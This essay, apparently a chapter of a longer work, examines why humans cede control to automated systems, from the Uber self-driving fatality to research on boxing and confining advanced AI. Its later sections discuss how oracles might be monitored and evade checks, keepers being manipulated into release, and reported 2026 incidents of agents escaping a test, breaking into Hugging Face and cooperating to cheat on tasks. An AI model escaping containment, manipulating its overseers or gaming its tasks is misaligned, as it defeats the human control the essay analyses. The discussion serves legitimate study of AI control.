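In February 2018, Pinker said on a podcast that if Elon Musk were serious about the threat from AI, he would stop building self-driving cars, and that Musk clearly wasn't worried about his cars mowing people down. Musk replied that Pinker didn't understand the difference between narrow AI, such as a car's, and general AI (Morris (2018), in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard’s Steven Pinker*). On 18 March, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

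The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

- **5.6 seconds before impact:** The car's radar detects Herzberg. The system classifies her as a vehicle.
- **5.2 to 1.5 seconds:** The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. At each change the system discards the record of her earlier movement, so it predicts that she will stay where she is or move along the next lane.
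- **1.2 seconds:** The system recognizes that it is about to hit her. It suppresses braking for one second and gives the operator no alert.
- **0.2 seconds:** An alarm sounds, and the system plans a gradual slowdown.
- **0.02 seconds:** The operator turns the steering wheel. The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay so that the system's false alarms wouldn't make the car brake violently. They relied on the human operator to deal with real emergencies. They also hadn't programmed the system to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and the company trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers.

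Uber's converted Volvo came with its own emergency braking. Uber switched this off while its system was driving, partly because the two radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. With the standard emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

So the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was the only safeguard left. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, and she looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

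About five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, who then did both jobs. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Like the Patriot crews, the operators had to stay alert while almost nothing happened, and the NTSB noted that people get worse at spotting a system's failures as the failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

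Companies do test AI before they sell it, as Pinker said, but Uber ran this test on a public road. Uber also removed several protections one by one, each for a reason that made some sense on its own. According to the voluntary release argument, this is how people would lose control.

### Who was punished

In March 2019 the prosecutor reviewing the case found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). By then Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme (Fortune, 2019). Another prosecutor's office charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program, not the show, and that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber sent her out without a second employee (NHPR, *Backup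 driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

The NTSB, whose job is to explain accidents and not to assign blame, named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing factor. Marc Green objected to that ranking in *Death By Uber 4*, arguing that she was bound to lose vigilance after so many uneventful trips. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation.

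Vasquez deserves some of the blame, because a bored operator can still choose not to stream a television show. But Uber could easily have predicted that some of its operators would stop watching the road, and its recordings would have shown which ones did.

Vasquez became what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can take the moral and legal blame when it fails. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person protects the technology and the companies behind it.

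Elish's first full example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators turned off emergency cooling pumps that the automatic system had started, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no gauge that directly showed the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe that set off the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but says that focusing on them hides the role of the designers, managers and regulators who put them in that position.

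Liability might not keep people in control. A manager who approves a program's decisions may be worth her salary even if she checks nothing, because she can take the blame. Liability can therefore persuade a firm to employ her so that it looks cautious, without giving her the time, information or authority to change what the program decides.

Vasquez took the criminal blame, but Uber suffered most of the commercial damage. It stopped testing on public roads for nine months, and when it resumed, it put two people in each car, left Volvo's emergency brakes on and installed cameras that report inattentive drivers immediately. At the end of 2020 it gave up and handed its self-driving business to another company, Aurora.

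### When the maker has to pay

Courts haven't always put all the blame on the person behind the wheel. In 2019 a Tesla driver in Florida, using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system, bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car ran through a junction, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla was told to pay about $43 million of the roughly $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

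In two earlier cases, both in 2023, Californian juries decided that Autopilot was not to blame for crashes over which drivers or their families had sued Tesla. In 2022 Californian prosecutors charged a driver with manslaughter after his Tesla ran a red light on Autopilot in 2019 and killed two people. The Miami verdict shows that a maker can lose even when a human was plainly careless, but it came more than six years after the crash, and a company competing for customers may care more about the next six months.

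Companies find it harder to deflect blame when their cars have no driver. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the company had also withheld information. Cruise reportedly paid the woman at least $8 million, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi service in 2024.

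Air Canada has tried the defence that Mind Matters imagined. Its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers, and he claimed the difference in fare. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and made Air Canada pay.

The largest test so far concerns AI agents. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). No individual was approving each of the agents' actions, so the company has no human operator like Vasquez to blame. The allegation is unproven, but if California wins, developers will have a strong reason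 to restrict what their agents can do during tests.

The record shows liability to be more effective than Elish's examples suggest. Companies do pay, and the more completely they remove the human, the harder it is to make someone else pay instead. This should make a rich company hesitate to adopt full autonomy, but it could also tempt the company to stop just short of it and keep a person at the wheel who takes most of the blame.

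### Do people want to stay in control?

Institutions would matter less if people already disliked handing decisions to machines. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested whether people do in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In several of their experiments, participants and a statistical model each used application data to predict how well business students would do. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or on a human's, usually their own.

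The human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's. Yet people who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat the human. They seemed to forgive their own mistakes more easily than the model's, which fits Hanson's remark about regulators.

Three years later the same researchers found a simple remedy. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), participants predicted how school pupils had scored in a maths test, in percentiles from 1 to 100. They knew that the model's estimates were wrong by an average of 17.5 percentiles. One experiment varied how far they could adjust each estimate if they chose to use the model:

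| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

A change of two percentiles makes hardly any difference to a forecast that is typically wrong by 17.5 percentiles. But it persuaded about a fifth of participants to accept the model, nearly as many as a change of ten percentiles did.

This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that the wish for control will protect people. People did want control, but a tiny amount satisfied them. A company could offer its managers a slider that moves an AI's budget by 2% and meet much less resistance to letting the AI decide the other 98%. Accepting so little control was good in the experiment because the model performed better than the people, but it would be bad if the model had a serious flaw.

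Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people may not be averse to algorithms in the first place. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. The researchers measured how far they moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Participants gave advice an average weight of 0.45 when they believed it came from an algorithm, and 0.30 when they believed the same advice came from other people. A weight of 0.45 means that someone who guessed that a man in a photograph weighed 160 pounds, and was then advised 180, would change her answer to 169. National security professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary participants did, and their answers were less accurate as a result.

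The two sets of findings are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail and Dietvorst's had. People may therefore accept a new system readily, turn against it after a visible mistake, and use it again once they have a little control over what it does. All of these experiments used harmless forecasting tasks, so they can't show how a hospital or an army would behave. They do suggest that distrust depends on errors people can see, so a system that is usually right but has a rare, hidden flaw would provoke very little distrust.

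### Institutions and the pace of change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the current version of the institutional argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguished inventing an AI method from building products with it and from adopting those products. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes can kill, because organizations have to change how they work and regulators have to be convinced. They also argued that a badly controlled AI is usually a bad product, and pointed out that driverless car companies with poor safety records had fallen behind.

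Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani updated the case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but still think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. Unlike Pinker, they urge reform rather than relying on existing institutions to cope, and they describe society's ability to withstand shocks as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

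Driverless cars support the objection, since Google and Waymo needed a decade to get from the first announcement to public rides. Software agents have spread much faster, and Claude Code's users needed no licence to switch off its permission checks. An office program can be given more freedom through a change in its settings, without the roads, permits and insurance that a car needs. So the institutions that slowed Uber may have little control over much of what AI agents do.

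Competition also affects the institutions themselves. When the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's oversight duty, it cited late technical standards, but it presented the wider package as a way to make European companies more competitive. American states had already competed for driverless cars. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company refused to apply for a permit. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them and promised less regulation. He banned Uber's tests 15 months later, after Herzberg's death. The NTSB found that Arizona still had no process for checking the safety of such tests before they began.

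## What voluntary release did to confinement as a safety strategy

Confinement is an older plan than regulation, and it restricts the AI itself rather than the people who own it. Researchers who worked on confinement in the 2010s mostly asked whether a very intelligent system could escape, and said much less about why the people confining it would keep wanting to do so.

### The box and its designers

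In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described an ideal he called the "leakproof singularity", the singularity being a runaway process in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. Researchers would create advanced AIs inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak out, and watch how they behaved before giving them access to the real one. Chalmers conceded that a perfect seal is "impossible, or at least pointless", because an AI that affects nobody is useless and even watching it lets information out. Information can also leak in. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that an AI that knows some human psychology could try to manipulate its keepers, but keeping it unaware that people exist would greatly limit the jobs it could do for them.

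Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied a boxed oracle in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They suggested several ways to catch one that was lying or misbehaving:

- Mix questions with known answers in among the real ones.
- Leave a "honeypot", something the AI would value, in a place it is forbidden to go.
- Put the same question to several different AIs and compare the answers.

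The first check can easily miss lies. Suppose an oracle lies in 5 of its 100 answers, chosen at random, and 10 of the questions are tests. The keeper has a 42% chance of catching at least one lie, and less if the oracle can guess which questions are tests. The three researchers thought that every project should use physical barriers, but found the exercise as a whole discouraging.

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, borrowed the problem from computer security, where engineers had long tried to stop programs from passing on information without permission. He ranked the ways of communicating with an AI from unrestricted conversation to no communication, and recommended a level in between, where people ask only "safe questions" that a human could answer unaided, given time. His example is a researcher choosing between two cancer cures. If the cures look equally promising and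 each would take three years to develop, choosing by coin toss wastes 18 months on average. The AI could save that time with a single bit, which leaves almost no room for a hidden message.

He claimed only that the protocol might delay the harm. A later survey, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), describes a procedure in which a team starts with the tightest restrictions and gradually relaxes them until it can communicate with the system as freely as it wants. The procedure is careful, but it is also a gradual release. Where it stops depends on what the team wants, and a team with impatient customers will want freer communication each year.

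Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), assumed that the box was perfect and asked what an AI could still do through its answers. Their "counterfactual oracle" is scored only on answers that nobody reads, so it gains nothing by wording an answer to influence people. For example, a firm might ask it for next month's copper price. In one session out of 50, picked at random, a machine locks the answer away unread and later scores it against the real price. In the other 49, people read the answer and the oracle gets no score. Their second design can only choose from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe.

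These are clever ways to remove an oracle's motive for escaping, but they don't reduce its owner's motive for releasing it. They may even strengthen that motive, because a firm that wants an AI to buy its copper gets only a forecast from an oracle.

Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) was more pessimistic about escape, concluding that powerful AI can't be contained. Part of its evidence is a proof by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, which runs roughly as follows. If a program, `Harm`, could tell whether running any other program would hurt people, it could also be used to tell whether any harmless calculation ever finishes. Someone could write a second program that runs the calculation and does something harmful if it finishes. `Harm` would classify this second program as harmful only if the calculation finishes. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can work out whether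 every calculation finishes, so `Harm` can't exist.

*On Controllability of AI* acknowledges that the proof covers arbitrary programs. A keeper can refuse to run any program she can't vouch for, so the proof is weak evidence about whether a particular box would hold a particular AI.

These researchers did consider release. Chalmers expected people to lower the barriers once they judged an AI benign, and he knew that competition might lead them to ignore such constraints. James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy wrote *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) about boxes for testing an AI before use, so they must have expected someone to use it. But in these plans the keepers open the box because the AI has passed its tests. The voluntary-release argument is that the keepers would open it for other reasons, such as money or fear of a rival, whatever the tests had found.

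### Useful, but no solution

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought boxing was worth having as "a first line of defense", partly because a team might build an AGI without expecting to. Such a team may have spent little on security, but its AI might still be limited enough for a simple box to hold it. They therefore suggested developing confinement software that anyone could install cheaply. They were cautious even about this, partly because a box added afterwards is much less reliable than one planned from the start.

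They gave two reasons why boxing could not be enough. The first, already familiar, was that outside constraints gain time with weaker systems but are useless against a superintelligence. The second was that constraints make an AI less useful, so not everybody will apply them. For much the same reason, they called oracles a useful stepping stone but not a solution by themselves.

The second reason doesn't depend on how clever the AI is. Better locks answer the first and leave the second untouched.

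Defenders of confinement research reply that the box only has to hold for a while. Karnofsky suggested that the first team with a safe oracle could use its advice to become powerful enough to prevent anyone else from building an AGI. If that took six months, it wouldn't matter that owners tend to open boxes within a few years. But the plan only works if one team has a clear lead for those six months and everyone else accepts what it does with that lead. Neither looks likely while the leading companies are so closely matched.

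### Three ways out

In 2018, Sotala put the two worries into one scheme. An AI can gain autonomy if it escapes, through a technical weakness or by manipulating people, or if its owners release it. It can also stay confined while people do whatever it advises, like the corporate adviser whom no manager dares to contradict. The cases in the earlier sections fit this scheme.

| Case | Route | Complication |
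|---|---|---|
| Trading programs | Release, for profit and under competition | An exchange can still halt them |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Release, for speed | The Army drifted into it, and the Air Force later took control back |
| Drones that finish an attack after losing their signal | Release, under pressure from an enemy | A pilot still picks the target |
| APACHE | Confined but in control, as Friedman and Kahn feared | Doctors hardly reacted to similar estimates |
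| Claude Code with approval prompts | Close to confined but in control | Users approve almost everything, but most of it is harmless |
| Claude Code in automatic mode | Release, for convenience | A second AI checks the actions |
| Bayern's company without members | Release that the founder can't undo | Few founders would have a reason to do it |
| The Cosmist and the dying owner | Release, on principle or in desperation | Both are hypothetical |

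Claude Code moved from the third route to the second when users switched off the approval prompts, but little changed in practice because they had already been approving by habit. None of the cases is an escape, partly because the writers who collected most of them wanted to illustrate something else, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common escapes would be.

Escape and voluntary release are hard to tell apart when the AI persuades its keeper to let it out. In 2002 Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in two typed conversations with people who were sure they would keep it in, and both let it out. Sotala counts manipulation as a form of escape, even though the keeper lets the AI out. One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether the keeper would still have let it out if she had known all the facts. The AI escaped if it tricked her, but she released it if she understood the risk and wanted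 the profit. An AI that truthfully says it could cure her illness falls somewhere between the two.

### What a perfect box would achieve

Suppose, for illustration, that an advanced AI has a 10% chance of escaping and, independently, a 20% chance of being released by an owner. The chance that it gets free is then 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%. A perfect box would lower that only to 20%, because it would not stop an owner from releasing the AI.

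Confinement might even increase the overall risk. If its restrictions slowed the AI so much that the chance of people choosing to release it rose from 20% to 30%, the total chance of it getting out would rise from 28% to 30%, even though it could not escape on its own.

The two routes are probably not independent. In general,

chance of getting free = chance of escape + chance of release − chance of both

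where "both" covers an AI that would escape if its owner didn't release it first. With independence, "both" is 2%. At one extreme, every AI that could escape is also one that its owner would release anyway. "Both" is then 10%, the total is 20%, and a perfect box achieves nothing. At the other extreme the two never coincide, the total is 30%, and the box removes a third of it.

Carelessness is one likely link between escape and release, since an owner who skimps on confinement may also skimp on tests. Suppose half of all owners are careful, with a 2% chance of escape and a 4% chance of release, and half are careless, with 18% and 36%. The averages are still 10% and 20%, and the total chance of either is 26.7%, barely different from before, but careless owners account for nearly nine-tenths of it. If only the careful owners adopt perfect confinement, the total falls to 25.8%. Most of the benefit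 of better confinement would come from careless owners, who are the least likely to use it, which is a good argument for making it cheap.

A more basic objection applies to all of these calculations. Sotala agreed with critics that any single disaster scenario depends on many details, each of which makes it less likely, and each of his routes is such a scenario. Somebody has to build the AI and it has to get free, but it also has to be seriously flawed, and people have to fail to stop it in time, so most of the cases counted in the 28% might be harmless.

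Counting only flawed systems shifts the comparison in favour of confinement. Suppose a quarter of advanced AIs are flawed and only those try to escape. If 40% of them would succeed, the overall escape rate is the same 10%. Owners can't tell flawed AIs from sound ones, so they release 20% of each. The chance that an AI is both flawed and free is then 0.25 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8), or 13%.

| | Flawed and free, if owners release 20% | Flawed and free, if owners release 60% |
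|---|---|---|
| No change | 13% | 19% |
| Perfect box | 5% | 15% |
| Half as many flawed AIs | 6.5% | 9.5% |

With a 20% release rate, the perfect box is the best measure in the table, because escapes select for exactly the systems that ought to stay inside. With a 60% release rate it does little. The reduction it brings is

share of AIs that are flawed × chance that a flawed one escapes × chance that its owner would have kept it in

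and the last term shrinks towards zero as release becomes normal. Halving the number of flawed systems halves the danger at any release rate. (If people managed to stop nine in ten of the flawed systems that got free, every figure in the table would fall to a tenth, but the comparison would be the same.)

Confinement may still be useful even if owners would choose to release AI systems, but its value then depends on how owners behave, which most papers on AI confinement had left out.

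### Making AI safe to free, and agreeing not to free it

If people will release many AIs from confinement, an AI has to be safe without it. Sotala and Yampolskiy recommended confinement and oracles only for the medium term. For the long term, they considered the most promising approaches to be "value learning" and building AIs that resemble humans closely enough to pick up human values. In value learning, the AI starts with many possible accounts of what people want and uses evidence about people to work out which fits best, so nobody has to write down what the AI should want.

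They acknowledged the difficulties. People's desires change and conflict. A drug addict, for example, may want the drug while wishing he didn't, and an AI that learned only from his behavior would keep supplying it. The AI would also have to behave well from the start, while it still had much to learn.

Another proposal was to let AIs police one another, so that the others could stop any AI that went wrong. This deals with a single bad system after its release, but not with a flaw that most of the systems share. Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that the proposal required safe AIs to start with.

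The other response is coordination among the people who could release an AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation, though they did not know which kind would work best, because they thought an AGI arms race was one of the worst possible outcomes. They recognized that a single country's refusal might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and that limits might tempt other countries to hurry. They also reported a common view that an AGI project would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, but replied that cutting-edge research tends to need large investments, which outsiders might detect. Their reply still holds, at least for the most advanced models, because the data centres used to train them are hard to hide.

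Engineers can also reduce the temptation to release an AI. Owners open the box because confinement makes the AI less useful to them, so they will keep a less restrictive box shut for longer. The classifier in Claude Code and Bengio's proposed guardrail both let an agent work at close to full speed while a program blocks dangerous actions. Neither would count as a box in Chalmers's sense, but owners have much less reason to remove them.

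### When every system does as it is told

The calculations above treat a released AI as harmless unless it has a flaw. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues dispute this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI ever seized power and each one did roughly what its owner asked.

The argument is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without human workers, soldiers, taxpayers and audiences. Being needed in this way gives people influence even where they have no formal say, but that influence fades if AI does more of the work. If people did 5% of a country's work instead of 90%, a strike would be an inconvenience instead of stopping the country. A government that gets most of its revenue by taxing AI companies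 has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy, educated or content.

The losses can then reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying for weaker rules, which make it easier to replace more workers. As in the older argument, each decision may be sensible for whoever makes it.

Sotala had already described a gradual takeover, in which a society comes to depend on AI step by step. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds an explanation of why people would lose their influence, without assuming that any machine is defective. Confinement doesn't address this danger, because there is no particular AI to confine. Making each AI loyal to its owner isn't enough either, if the danger comes from how owners compete with one another.

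Critics answer that loyal AI would also help people see the problem coming. A voter could ask her own AI which party's plans would leave her with less say. People who own shares or land would still receive the income from them, and a slow process would give people years to tax, regulate or vote. Some critics think all the power is more likely to end up with a few people than with nobody, which would be terrible for everyone else but is a different problem.

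These are good reasons to doubt that the outcome is inevitable. They are less reassuring about people who own little, and a vote is worth less if the government can safely ignore the voters. The reply also assumes that people would act on the advice before they lost the means to do so, and it is hard to tell when that point is near. Nobody has convincingly estimated the probability of the whole process, which is longer and vaguer than any of Sotala's routes.

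### An escape in July and a debate in November 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and California later sued OpenAI over the break-in. This is the clearest case so far of the first route, and it shows that containment can still fail at a leading developer.

In the incidents that Bengio described in September, agents that were far from superintelligent cooperated to get out so that they could cheat on their tasks. The papers on boxes had mostly described a different kind of escape, in which one superintelligent AI talks its way past a guard. According to the consensus that Sotala and Yampolskiy reported, outside constraints should have bought time with systems like these. If a leading developer couldn't keep its agents inside a test, it would be rash to assume that the chance of escape is small, though one failure at one company doesn't prove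 that a better box would have failed too.

The two routes also overlapped. A developer can only find out what agents can do by letting them run programs and act without a person approving every step. OpenAI gave the agents that freedom inside the test, which also gave them the means to leave it. An oracle that printed one bit at a time could not have left, but it would have been useless for the test.

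Voluntary release became a public dispute in November, when news reports described staff at leading AI laboratories debating whether to release their strongest models.

The staff's debate over release counts against the simplest version of the argument, in which competition makes release automatic and leaves nothing to debate. But the debate doesn't show how long a laboratory would wait if a competitor went ahead, and the employees with doubts may not be the ones who decide.

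A laboratory could also keep its strongest model for internal use only. The model can still write the company's code, run its experiments and help build the next model, perhaps with nobody reading each step. The company has then released it from confinement and given it access to unusually valuable computers, even though customers can't buy it.
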